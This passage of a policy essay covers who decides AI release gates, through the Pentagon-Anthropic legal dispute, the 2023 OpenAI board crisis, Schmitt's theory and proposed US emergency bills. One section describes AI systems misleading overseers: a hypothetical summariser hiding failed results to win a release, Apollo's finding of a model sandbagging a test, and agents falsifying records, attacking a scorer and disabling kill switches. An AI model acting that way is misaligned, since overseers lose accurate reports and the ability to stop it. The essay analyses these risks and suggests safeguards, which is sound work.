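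More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any with Anthropic. The administration had apparently dropped the Defense Production Act threat, according to Lawfare. Late that night, OpenAI said it had agreed to let the department use its models in classified settings, a status that until recently only Anthropic had held, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. In an internal memo that soon leaked, Amodei, who was not a neutral judge because he runs a competitor, called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

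### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company filed two cases on 9 March. One went to a trial court in California and the other to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's order and the first designation on 26 March. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by ordinary means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

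Lin found that the case for the designation rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who was then negotiating the contract with Anthropic and whose office also hosts the Barrier Removal Board. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief instead. Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. The government stopped relying on that warning after Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly build limits into a future version.

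The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that this means covert acts, not open disagreement about a contract. She also found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which violates the First Amendment. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin described the measures as "an exercise of sovereign power, not contractual power", because they went far beyond a customer's choice of supplier and served to warn other companies. (She was using "sovereign" in a sense that Schmitt would not have accepted, since she assumed that a court could review such power.)

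Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump lacked authority to order the government-wide ban. Lin assessed it against the 1952 ruling in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authorisation from Congress. She found that Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his powers.

The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation. The United States had attacked Iran the weekend after Hegseth's announcement. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during "an active military conflict". At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's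 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop the model doing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a company which openly and honestly enforces its limits is not a supply chain risk under the law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's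 own words described narrower threats.

The majority's fear has some basis, because a developer could train a model to behave differently in some situations and tests might miss it. But every supplier poses this risk, and a company planning secret sabotage would do better to sign the contract quietly than to dispute it in public. The Pentagon's better argument is that a commander shouldn't have to prove sabotage before he stops relying on a supplier. But Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement, which requires no such proof.

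Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the court appears not to have decided on the request.

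### Who can still use Claude?

The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, although government lawyers told the California court that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. Civilian agencies may still buy Claude, as MeriTalk noted in April. Military contractors may still use it in work for their other customers. The legal summary *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government conceded this in the California case.

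Less is public about the intelligence agencies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports from April that the NSA had begun deploying Mythos. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and it was reportedly adopting Anthropic's newest model within weeks of another part of the department declaring the company a security risk. There appears to be no public account of whether the NSA still uses Mythos.

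### Limits on use and release gates

The two restrictions limit how Claude is used, whereas a release gate determines whether a model is released at all. Claude was already in service, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each version before fielding it. Nobody asked for permission to skip a test, so the dispute can't show whether officials would release a model that had failed one.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic can show what happens when a developer refuses a security official on safety grounds. A company that won't waive its own release test is in much the same position as one that won't drop a usage limit, and officials could threaten it in the same ways.

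The limit on autonomous weapons comes closest to a gate, because Anthropic's reason for it was that Claude was not yet reliable enough, and a better model might be. Michael claimed in a court declaration that Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call it in real time to ask for an exception. Under that arrangement, Anthropic would have decided whether to grant each waiver. A general would understandably object to having to call the company in the middle of an operation.

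Enforcement is also different. Anthropic's limits were only promises in a contract. It couldn't see what the military asked Claude or block a forbidden use, so the Pentagon could have broken the promise and Anthropic might never have found out. By contrast, officials who want a model that its developer hasn't handed over need someone to cooperate or steal it. The Pentagon still spent months trying to change the contract's wording. It may have feared leaks, lawsuits or refusals by the model itself, but its conduct suggests that officials wanted permission as well as access, which is some evidence against the view that written limits mean nothing to powerful people.

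### Thompson's argument from power

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks the dispute is about something more basic than contract terms. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rules bind only where somebody has the power to enforce them.
2. Some technologies, such as nuclear weapons, are powerful enough to limit what even the United States can do.
3. AI may become one of them.
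4. A private company with the last word over such a technology is building a power that rivals the state.
5. No state will tolerate such a rival if it can prevent it.
6. So, if AI develops this way, Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove Amodei.

Amodei made the third premise easier to defend when he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson grants that today's models don't rival the US military, so his conclusion is about where the technology is heading. He also says he doesn't want Anthropic destroyed, and that Hegseth's ban on all business with contractors seemed to go beyond the law.

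The fourth premise is the weakest. Anthropic refused two uses of its own product, and such a refusal gives a company the final say only if nobody else can supply the same thing. If five companies sell models of similar quality, a government that dislikes one company's terms can try the other four. The premise becomes much more plausible if one company pulls far ahead. The conclusion also leaves out the obvious option of changing supplier, and Thompson himself says one could see replacing Claude with an alternative as the proper end to the stand-off.

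His first premise comes from international relations, where no world government can enforce a judgment. Inside the United States, a company can sue the defence secretary, and Anthropic won an order that kept the wider boycott from taking effect.

Like Schmitt, Thompson asks who has the power to act once the legal arguments are over, but he doesn't share Schmitt's theory. His argument doesn't depend on an emergency or a suspension of law, and it doesn't place the president above American law. He wants Congress to pass new surveillance laws and strengthen oversight. He also describes a motive that can be used to make predictions, which Schmitt's definition of the sovereign doesn't include. But the motive is to control the developer, and a government that had gained control might keep the release gates as they were or make them stricter. Even if Thompson's argument is completely right, it gives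 no reason to expect waivers.

### Luckey's argument from elections

Thompson also likes an argument made by Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, but distinguishes it from his own. Luckey asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He points out that words such as "autonomous" and "defensive" have no settled meaning, so a company that gets to interpret them in its contract is making military policy. Heron's developer had the same difficulty with "well-defended" networks.

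Luckey's argument would apply even to a surveillance system that threatened no government's power, but a dictator could not use it to justify a claim on anybody. Thompson's argument would support a dictator's claim as well as a president's.

Luckey is right that a supplier shouldn't direct military operations. But elected governments can agree to limits in a contract, and this one did. If it came to dislike them, it could stop buying Claude. A company isn't obliged to sell its product for every purpose just because voters choose the president. Voters also choose Congress, which passed the statutes restricting when a defence secretary may blacklist a supplier. Luckey's argument supports the Pentagon's decision to leave much better than it supports punishing Anthropic.

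### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said it had never objected to a particular operation. The Pentagon disputed this. According to an earlier Semafor report quoted by Stratechery, an Anthropic official seemed to disapprove of Claude's use in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied objecting, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop the use he complained about.

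Amodei argued that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" for autonomous weapons and offered to work with the department on improving the models. A car maker who knows that the brakes fail at high speed can reasonably refuse to sell the car for racing, even to a customer who accepts the risk, because other people will be on the road. The department has its own testers and might have reached a different conclusion, but Anthropic knew a lot about how its models fail, and its concern about reliability was a sensible reason to withhold them.

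The argument about surveillance is more political. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Amodei worried that AI could assemble these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, for millions of people at once, and that the law had not caught up. Thompson is uncomfortable with this too, but thinks Congress should fix it. He is probably right that Congress should write the general rule. In the meantime, it is fairly modest for a company to decline to take part, since Congress can still legislate and the Pentagon can buy from other companies.

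### Did the state simply override?

The Pentagon did not obtain Claude without Anthropic's safety limits. This is evidence against the claim that whoever controls state security overrides safety limits that get in the way, but only moderate evidence, because the government never used the Defense Production Act. Officials may have doubted that the Act would hold up in court. Or they may not have needed it because OpenAI was ready to sign, in which case the episode is little evidence of what they would do without an alternative. Also, if officials had used the Act to compel Anthropic, they would have been relying on a statute, so this would have been an override in the strict sense only if they had gone beyond what the statute allows.

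The Pentagon's switch to OpenAI counts against the claim that the state can make any developer comply, but it supports the weaker claim that the state can get the abilities it wants from some developer. How strongly it supports the weaker claim depends on OpenAI's terms. The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI accepted any lawful use without further limits or whether its safety layer is a real constraint. In the first case, the Pentagon got what it wanted within hours of the deadline. In the second, it accepted from OpenAI something close to what it had punished Anthropic for requesting.

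In either case, one developer's refusal does little to protect the public if a similarly capable rival will agree. The same would be true of a release gate, because an official who can't get Heron after it fails its test may be able to get a similar model from a company that tests less carefully.

The courts stopped much of the punishment but not the change of supplier. Judge Lin's injunction came 27 days after Hegseth's announcement, soon enough to prevent losses that Anthropic put at billions of dollars in 2026. This counts against the prediction that outside review always comes too late. The D.C. Circuit's rulings support Vermeule's expectation that judges will defer on national security, since the court openly cited the war when it refused to intervene in April. Katsas's phrase "reasonably feared" also recalls the wartime detention case in which British judges accepted a minister's word,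 though his court examined the department's reasons. Neither court decided whether the government may force a developer to remove a safety limit.

The punishment may also have discouraged other companies from setting limits. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. A developer that saw this may leave its own limits out of its next contract, and nobody outside the company would know it had considered them. This deterrent effect is probably the best evidence for the claim that security officials get their way, but also the hardest to measure.

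### Was this a real emergency?

A follower of Schmitt could reply that nobody's survival was at stake, so the state had no reason to use its full strength. Much of the evidence supports this. Hegseth was willing to keep an alleged security risk in military systems for up to six months. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say "I think we are very close here." Lin found no urgency that would excuse the government from giving Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. This looks more like a bitter procurement dispute than a response to a threat to the state.

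According to Morse, however, the D.C. Circuit upheld an immediate blacklisting on grounds of urgent national security. Two courts reviewed whether the matter was urgent and reached different answers, although on Schmitt's account courts have no authority to decide that question. The dispute also took place during a war in which the armed forces were using the disputed product. If a follower of Schmitt doesn't count that as an emergency, they should say in advance what would count.

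A harder test would be a model with no substitute, and Mythos may have come close in April. Senior White House officials had what Anthropic described as "productive and constructive" talks with Amodei about working together, even as government lawyers were fighting the company in court, and the government did not try to seize the model. This is mild evidence that governments bargain with a company even when they badly want its product. But Anthropic was offering Mythos for defensive work, and there is no public sign that the talks required it to give up a limit. If officials wanted such a model for an attack during a war and its only developer refused, Thompson would expect them to compel the developer, and he may well be right.

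## Who would hold the deciding role?

At present nobody would hold all of it. Schmitt's sovereign decides alone, but anyone who wants to release a model that failed its test needs four kinds of power, and different people have them:

1. Legal authority, meaning the right under some rule to suspend the gate.
2. Practical ability to release the model, which takes its weights, computers to run it on, and staff who will do the work.
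3. Control of the information on which the decision rests.
4. The last word if others object.

Schmitt could treat these as one power because a head of state who suspends a constitution usually also commands the army. But a president who wants Heron has to get it from a company. Blocking Heron would be easier, since a letter was enough to take two of Anthropic's models offline in June. A president can't publish weights by letter when only the developer has them. A president can therefore be close to sovereign over stopping a model but have fairly little power to release one.

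### Who has which power?

The president's legal authority depends on who set the gate. He and his ministers can waive tests their own departments created, but not tests required by statute, unless the statute lets them. They have no authority over OpenAI's or Anthropic's release rules, which are company policies. If a developer held back a model the president wanted, he would have to persuade the company or try to compel it, and neither court in the Anthropic cases decided whether he could compel it. Within the executive branch, he makes the final decision because he can dismiss a minister who disagrees.

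Security agencies' power is mostly over information. Under the June executive order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as covered, using a classified threshold. The president could overrule the director, but he would need evidence that the director was wrong, and most of it would come from the same agencies. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it judges which hacking models are too dangerous while wanting a good one for its own work of breaking into foreign computers. It was reportedly using Mythos in April.

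Company leaders come closest to holding all four powers. They wrote the gate, they have the weights, and their staff run the tests. In a September letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations urged the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards in the companies' place (ARI, 2026). They complained that the companies had told the public too little about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. Binding standards would take away some of the companies' legal authority, but the government would still learn about most failures from the companies, which is presumably why the organisations also asked for mandatory independent audits.

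Courts make the final decision on what the law allows, but they can't act until somebody sues, they rely mostly on what the parties tell them, and they can't release anything. Legislatures could write a gate into law or abolish one, and they can summon witnesses, but they are slow, and an American president can veto what Congress passes.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, have the model tested, and order the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market, subject to review by the EU's courts. An American waiver wouldn't bind the Commission, so a developer planning a single worldwide launch might have to satisfy both the Commission and the US government. But the Commission couldn't recall model weights once they had been published.

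| | Legal authority to suspend a gate | Practical ability to release | Control of information | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President and ministers | Over executive rules, not company policies | None without the developer | Depend on agencies and companies | Strong within the executive |
| Security agencies | Can set classified thresholds | None without the developer | Strong on foreign threats | Weak if the president disagrees |
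| Company leaders and boards | Over their own gates | Strong if staff cooperate | Strong on test results | Strong unless a government steps in |
| Company staff | None | Strong if they act together | Run the tests | Can make a decision unworkable |
| Courts | Can rule a waiver unlawful | None | Depend on the parties | Final on the law, often late |
| Legislatures | Over gates set by statute | None | Can summon witnesses | Strong but slow |
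| European Commission | Over some EU requirements | None | Can demand documents and tests | Within the EU, subject to its courts |
| AI systems | None | None by design | Possibly strong, which is conjecture | None |

### The board that fired Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had clear legal authority to remove Altman as chief executive, but it lost the dispute that followed. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a company. The company's investors, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seats on the board. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and his ally Greg Brockman.

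Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove Altman three days earlier, also signed. By Wednesday Altman was back in charge, and only one of the four directors who had fired him was still on the board.

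Nobody seriously disputed that the directors were entitled to do what they did. But the company consisted largely of people who could leave, and Microsoft had the computers and the money to employ them. Without an employer willing to take nearly everyone at once, the letter would have been much less frightening. Many employees were probably loyal to Altman. They were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have ruined the sale.

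The board also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If the directors' complaint about candour was right, the person they were supposed to supervise had been deciding what they were told.

The directors' formal authority still gave them bargaining power, and Altman had to accept an outside investigation and stay off the new board until March 2024. The law firm that investigated found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. It also found that the dispute came from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, so the episode is only indirect evidence about release gates. A board that tried to stop a lucrative launch might meet the same resistance, or many of its safety staff might support it.

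OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and the company became a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated mission as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took a stake of about 26%, and Microsoft took about 27%. The Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, and the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release.

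The committee is an improvement on the old board because its power is much more specific and two state officials have a reason to care whether OpenAI respects it. But it still learns about most test results from the company's employees, who own shares and could still threaten to leave if the committee stopped a launch they wanted.

### Schmitt on access to the ruler

In 1954 Schmitt published *Dialogue on Power and Access to the Holder of Power*, a short dialogue written for radio. A young man who assumes that powerful people do what they like questions an older man called C.S. The older man says that power comes from people obeying other people, not from nature or God. The ruler is therefore an ordinary human being who gets tired and can read only so many reports. He has to rely on advisers, and anyone who advises him already has a share of his power.

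Schmitt pictures an antechamber outside every room where somebody rules, with a corridor leading in. Ministers wait there, but so do secretaries, doctors and confessors. No ruler can abolish the antechamber, because a ruler who dismissed all his advisers would know nothing. As power is concentrated in fewer hands, people compete harder for the corridor and the ruler becomes more isolated.

One of Schmitt's examples is the fall of Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, in 1890. Bismarck and Emperor Wilhelm II disagreed about several policies, but Schmitt thinks they mainly quarrelled over access to the emperor. An order of 1852 required Prussian ministers to go through the prime minister, a post Bismarck also held, before reporting to the king. Wilhelm wanted to hear from the ministers directly, but Bismarck insisted on the order and had to resign.

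The dialogue retracts much of *Political Theology*. If advisers share the ruler's power, then the person who decides on the exception may be choosing between options that someone else has prepared. The suggestion that nobody is ever fully in charge was also convenient for Schmitt, who had once defended Hitler's murders. But his own example shows the limits of the idea, since an adviser's power lasts only while the ruler doesn't turn to others. Bismarck controlled the corridor to the emperor and still lost his job once the emperor noticed and objected.

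This suggests that whoever decides at a release gate should have several independent sources of information. Britain's AI Security Institute was one such source for anyone who doubted an American verdict on Mythos 5.1, until the White House asked for the model to be kept from it. Schmitt's account also weakens the case for giving one trusted person the power to waive a test. A single safety officer can decide quickly, but her decisions depend much more on whoever writes her briefings.

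Information can also fail to reach the people making a decision when nobody is scheming. OpenAI's leaders, for example, let the evaluations resume in July without knowing about the agents' message board.

### When the adviser is an AI system

Executives and officials increasingly get their information from AI systems. METR's investigators already relied on them for the records of the Hugging Face attack, and safety staff will often have to do the same. If Heron makes 100 attempts to break into networks and each produces a thousand pages of logs, an executive will read a summary of the logs that a model may well have written.

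Suppose the model that writes the summary classifies 12 of the 31 networks Heron broke into as badly configured and leaves them out. The chief executive reads that Heron broke into 19, which is under the limit of 20, and approves the release. Nobody has waived anything, and Schmitt's question about who decides on the exception doesn't come up, because nobody in charge knows there is an exception to decide on.

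The model might be right about the 12 networks, or it might have made an honest mistake. People might have rewarded it for good news during training. Or it might be misaligned and trying to get Heron released, perhaps because Heron is a copy of itself. The chief executive would see the same page in each case. A threat assessment could go wrong in the same way if a model told the president that a rival was two weeks ahead when the evidence suggested six.

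There is some evidence that models can behave like this. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, gave several models an arithmetic test and let them find a document stating that a model scoring above 50% would have some of its abilities removed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which normally scored about 99%, dropped to about 34%. The setting was artificial and the model is now old. The result shows that a model can fail a test on purpose, but it doesn't show that any model has got through a real gate that way.

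There appears to be no public case of an AI system causing an official or executive to waive a safety test, so the rest of the argument is conjecture, though not far-fetched. OpenAI's agents attacked another company to learn how a scorer worked, and some agents falsified small parts of the record. A system trying to pass a release test would have similar reasons to interfere with the summary of its results.

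Even then, the system would be influencing a decision, which is different from making it. A thermometer influences whether a doctor prescribes something, but the doctor, who can take the temperature again, examine the patient, and ignore a reading of 60 degrees, still decides. Likewise, the chief executive is still deciding if she could check the summary against another source and would act differently if it were wrong. If she has no other source and has approved the last forty recommendations without questioning any of them, she keeps the legal authority and will rightly get the blame, but the system has most of the control. It still wouldn't be Schmitt's sovereign, because she could stop using it at any time.

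An AI adviser could be worse than Bismarck in one respect. He advised one emperor, while the same model might brief the developer's safety officer, the agency that reviews her decision and the congressional staff who oversee the agency. Three checks that look independent could then share the same flaw. This too is conjecture, but the problem is easy to guard against. The reviewers could use a model from another company, and people could read a random sample of the logs. If Heron's evaluators reread ten of the 31 successful attempts, they would have about a 99% chance of picking at least one of the 12 that the summary left out.

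A model could also gain some practical ability to decide by making itself hard to switch off. According to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, models have been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the kill switch. A model that succeeded would have a kind of veto over being withdrawn, even without legal authority.

Naked Punch's *AI and Constitutive Power* takes this idea further by applying Agamben and Benjamin to the "constitution" Anthropic wrote to shape its models' values. The essay describes writing the constitution as a sovereign act that the document can't justify, and argues that nothing in it could stop a sufficiently capable model from revolting. A text can't enforce itself, but Anthropic also uses this one in training to influence what the model's aims will be, whereas a national constitution applies to people who already have their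 own aims. Whether that works is a question about training that a theory of constitutions can't answer.

### Has the exception moved into software?

Some scholars think that digital systems already hold powers like those of Schmitt's sovereign, or that they govern by the kind of exception Agamben describes. Dan McQuillan's *Algorithmic States of Exception* (2015) is one of the earliest versions of this argument. Companies and security services collect huge amounts of data and use software to find correlations in it and predict who will commit a crime or miss a payment. Officials then act on the prediction, although the person has done nothing and may never learn why the police stopped him. McQuillan argues that the prediction has what Agamben called the force of law without being law, and that privacy rules don't cover it.

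This is a good description of what being on a secret list feels like. But McQuillan calls such measures exceptions even though a law often authorises them and a court can review them. In 2014, for instance, a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the government's procedure for challenging a place on the no-fly list was unconstitutional. McQuillan's account fits the classified threshold for frontier models better, because a developer can't see the threshold and has no formal way to contest the result.

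Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that companies first develop AI within the law, or in its loopholes, and that the systems then become so autonomous that the distinction between legal and illegal no longer applies to them. He thinks applying legal rules to an AI agent is a category mistake, because the agent is not a legal person and doesn't fear punishment. He expects both democratic and authoritarian states to lose control.

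A dog isn't a legal person either, but courts readily make its owner pay for a bite. Congress could make developers liable for what their agents do in the same way. Veitch would be right about a system that no person or company could control any longer, because the law would have nobody useful to punish. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not beyond control, since OpenAI was running them on its own computers.

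Other writers locate the new power in the companies. Benjamin Bratton's *The Stack* (2016) describes the world's computing as a single accidental structure with six layers, from the minerals in the ground up to the user. In this structure, cloud platforms take over some of the work of states, such as verifying people's identities and controlling what they can access. Bratton draws on Schmitt's later writing about how great powers divide up the earth, and he treats Google's conflict with China around 2010 as a clash between two kinds of sovereignty. He doesn't think states are finished, and Naked Punch quotes him describing their authority as "never more entrenched and ubiquitous and never more obsolete and brittle".

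That sentence is hard to test, because both a strong state and a weak one would confirm it. The events of June 2026 support its first half. Anthropic ran a service with users worldwide, and one official's letter took it offline within hours.

In *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, Gane and Burrows (2026) examine the ideas of the people who finance these companies, mainly through *The Sovereign Individual*. This 1997 book by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg predicted that technology would let a rich and mobile elite escape taxes and democratic control. The investor Peter Thiel has called it the most influential book he has read. Gane and Burrows argue that AI is becoming the way this elite escapes. Companies such as Palantir, which Thiel co-founded, sell governments systems that officials can't easily replace, so democratic oversight begins only after the state depends on them.

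The point about dependence is useful, because a government that can't do without a model will find it harder to enforce a gate against the company that makes the model. The rest of the argument is weaker evidence about who decides. Gane and Burrows describe their method as "affinity-tracing rather than causal demonstration", so they show that powerful people share certain ideas, not that the ideas caused anything. They list "Sovereignty & Exception" among their keywords but cite neither Schmitt nor Agamben. Davidson and Rees-Mogg's sovereign individual is also nearly the opposite of Schmitt's sovereign, who issues the state's commands rather than avoiding them.

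Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, are more cautious. They expect states and companies to cooperate and compete at the same time, and don't think the companies will replace states. They describe three ways AI gives governments and companies power: it can help them get a particular result, put them in a position that others depend on, or change what people want and consider normal. They also separate sovereignty *over* AI, where a state regulates the companies, from sovereignty *through* AI, where it governs with the companies' help.

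The prediction of both cooperation and conflict fits 2026 better than any of the bolder theories. The Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 while government agencies were among its permitted users. But it doesn't help us work out who would win a particular conflict, which depends on who has the weights, who has the evidence, and how soon a court could rule.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

If the four powers are already divided, the obvious reform is to keep them divided by law. The simplest proposal is Bruce Ackerman's plan for emergencies, which would let the executive act alone for a week or two. It would then need a majority in the legislature to continue for two months, then 60% for the next two months, then 70%, then 80%. Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that the government wouldn't control everything the legislature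 hears.

Schmitt would ask who decides that there is an emergency. Ackerman can answer that the legislature decides by vote after the first two weeks, and that nobody has to define an emergency to count votes. This is a good answer, but a government could still avoid the process at the start by claiming that its action isn't an emergency measure and so needs no vote. For release gates, the law could prevent this by tying the vote to an event that others can check, such as the release of a model that scored above the limit.

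Rising majorities suit waivers much better than bans. After about four and a half months, just over 30% of the legislature can bring back the test if the president has waived it for Heron, but the same share can also put a truly dangerous model on sale if the government has banned it. Ackerman designed the scheme to protect liberty from the state, and it works less well when the state is acting to prevent harm.

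### Disclosure, courts and a congressional override

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The president would have to disclose any use of this power, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to override it. The best part of the proposal is that these safeguards would apply whichever statute the president relied on. Otherwise, an administration could avoid them by relabelling an emergency order as an export control.

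The president would first decide whether a model was dangerous enough to restrict, and a judge and then Congress could disagree. Congress's override is the weak part because the president could veto it, as he can veto a resolution to end a national emergency. In practice, it would need two-thirds of both houses. It would be better for every restriction to expire after, say, 60 days unless Congress voted to extend it. A president who wanted to keep a restriction would then have to persuade a majority.

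### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would give the secretary of commerce an emergency power to suspend a developer's work on a frontier model, its release, or its use inside the company if the secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is roughly a present or impending danger that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Because the bill covers internal use, the power could apply to a prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, if the danger was great enough.

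The secretary could issue a provisional order before making a full finding. It would last up to 45 days, during which the developer could ask for a hearing before the secretary or someone the secretary chose. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it any number of times with a new written finding each time. Congress would hear of every order within three days.

Under the bill, the answer to Schmitt's question is the secretary, who alone would have the final authority. The secretary must consult a new under secretary for AI security but doesn't need that official's agreement. The president would have a good deal of that authority in practice, since he can dismiss the secretary.

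Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The June ban on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. If it had been a provisional order under this bill, it could have ended before any judge could review whether the danger was real. A final order would go to a federal court in Washington, which could strike it down if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The 45 days are too long. Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's designation 17 days after Anthropic sued, and a court could review a short written statement of the danger faster than that.

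One clause of the bill makes this procedure the only way for anyone in the executive branch, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately. Officials might reply that they were worried about foreign spies rather than a catastrophe, as Lutnick more or less did in June. A judge would then have to decide what their real reason was. That isn't easy, but judges do it fairly often, and it is much better than letting the officials decide.

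The larger gap is that the bill barely covers a failure to stop a model, though it covers stopping one in detail. If a licensed outside auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk at one of the largest developers, it must tell the secretary within 72 hours. The emergency section doesn't require the secretary to act on the warning or to explain a refusal. A secretary who wanted Heron on the market could therefore waive this gate by doing nothing, leaving no order for Congress to read or a court to review. Congress could largely fix this by requiring written reasons within a few days of each warning. The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so the secretary couldn't use the emergency power against another department's lawful use of a model.

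### The AI Kill Switch Act

The other emergency bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown or a milder measure after determining, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident counts if a system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. It also counts if the system interferes with a shutdown, conceals an ability or intention from a monitor, or escapes control.

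A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no end date for the order.

Here the secretary decides whether the condition is met, but the condition is partly a matter of fact. Others can check whether ten people died, so a secretary who invented the deaths would probably lose in court. It is much harder to verify that an "intention" was concealed. The evidence would usually come from the company's own monitoring software, and the company must report an incident only once it becomes aware of it. The bill does let the secretary demand documents and testimony, and inspect the company's premises to check that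 it has obeyed, which would help a government that already suspected something.

The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began inside such a test. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents reached another company's servers, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and the company decides what to call a test. Congress should exclude only incidents whose effects stay inside the test.

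Neither bill is law. LegiScan's bill record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the House referred that bill to two committees on 23 July and lists no later action. The Kill Switch bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants the House to pass it before the new Congress meets in January, when he will become the fourth-ranking House Democrat. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, published a summary of changes to that bill. The changes would let states keep stricter laws, which the original text would have barred. She had not published the new text by the end of the month.

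The president could also veto either bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects that to push Congress towards lighter rules. The veto also makes it hard for Congress to limit the president's power over AI releases without his agreement, and he has less reason to agree now that companies wait for his officials' approval though no statute requires it.
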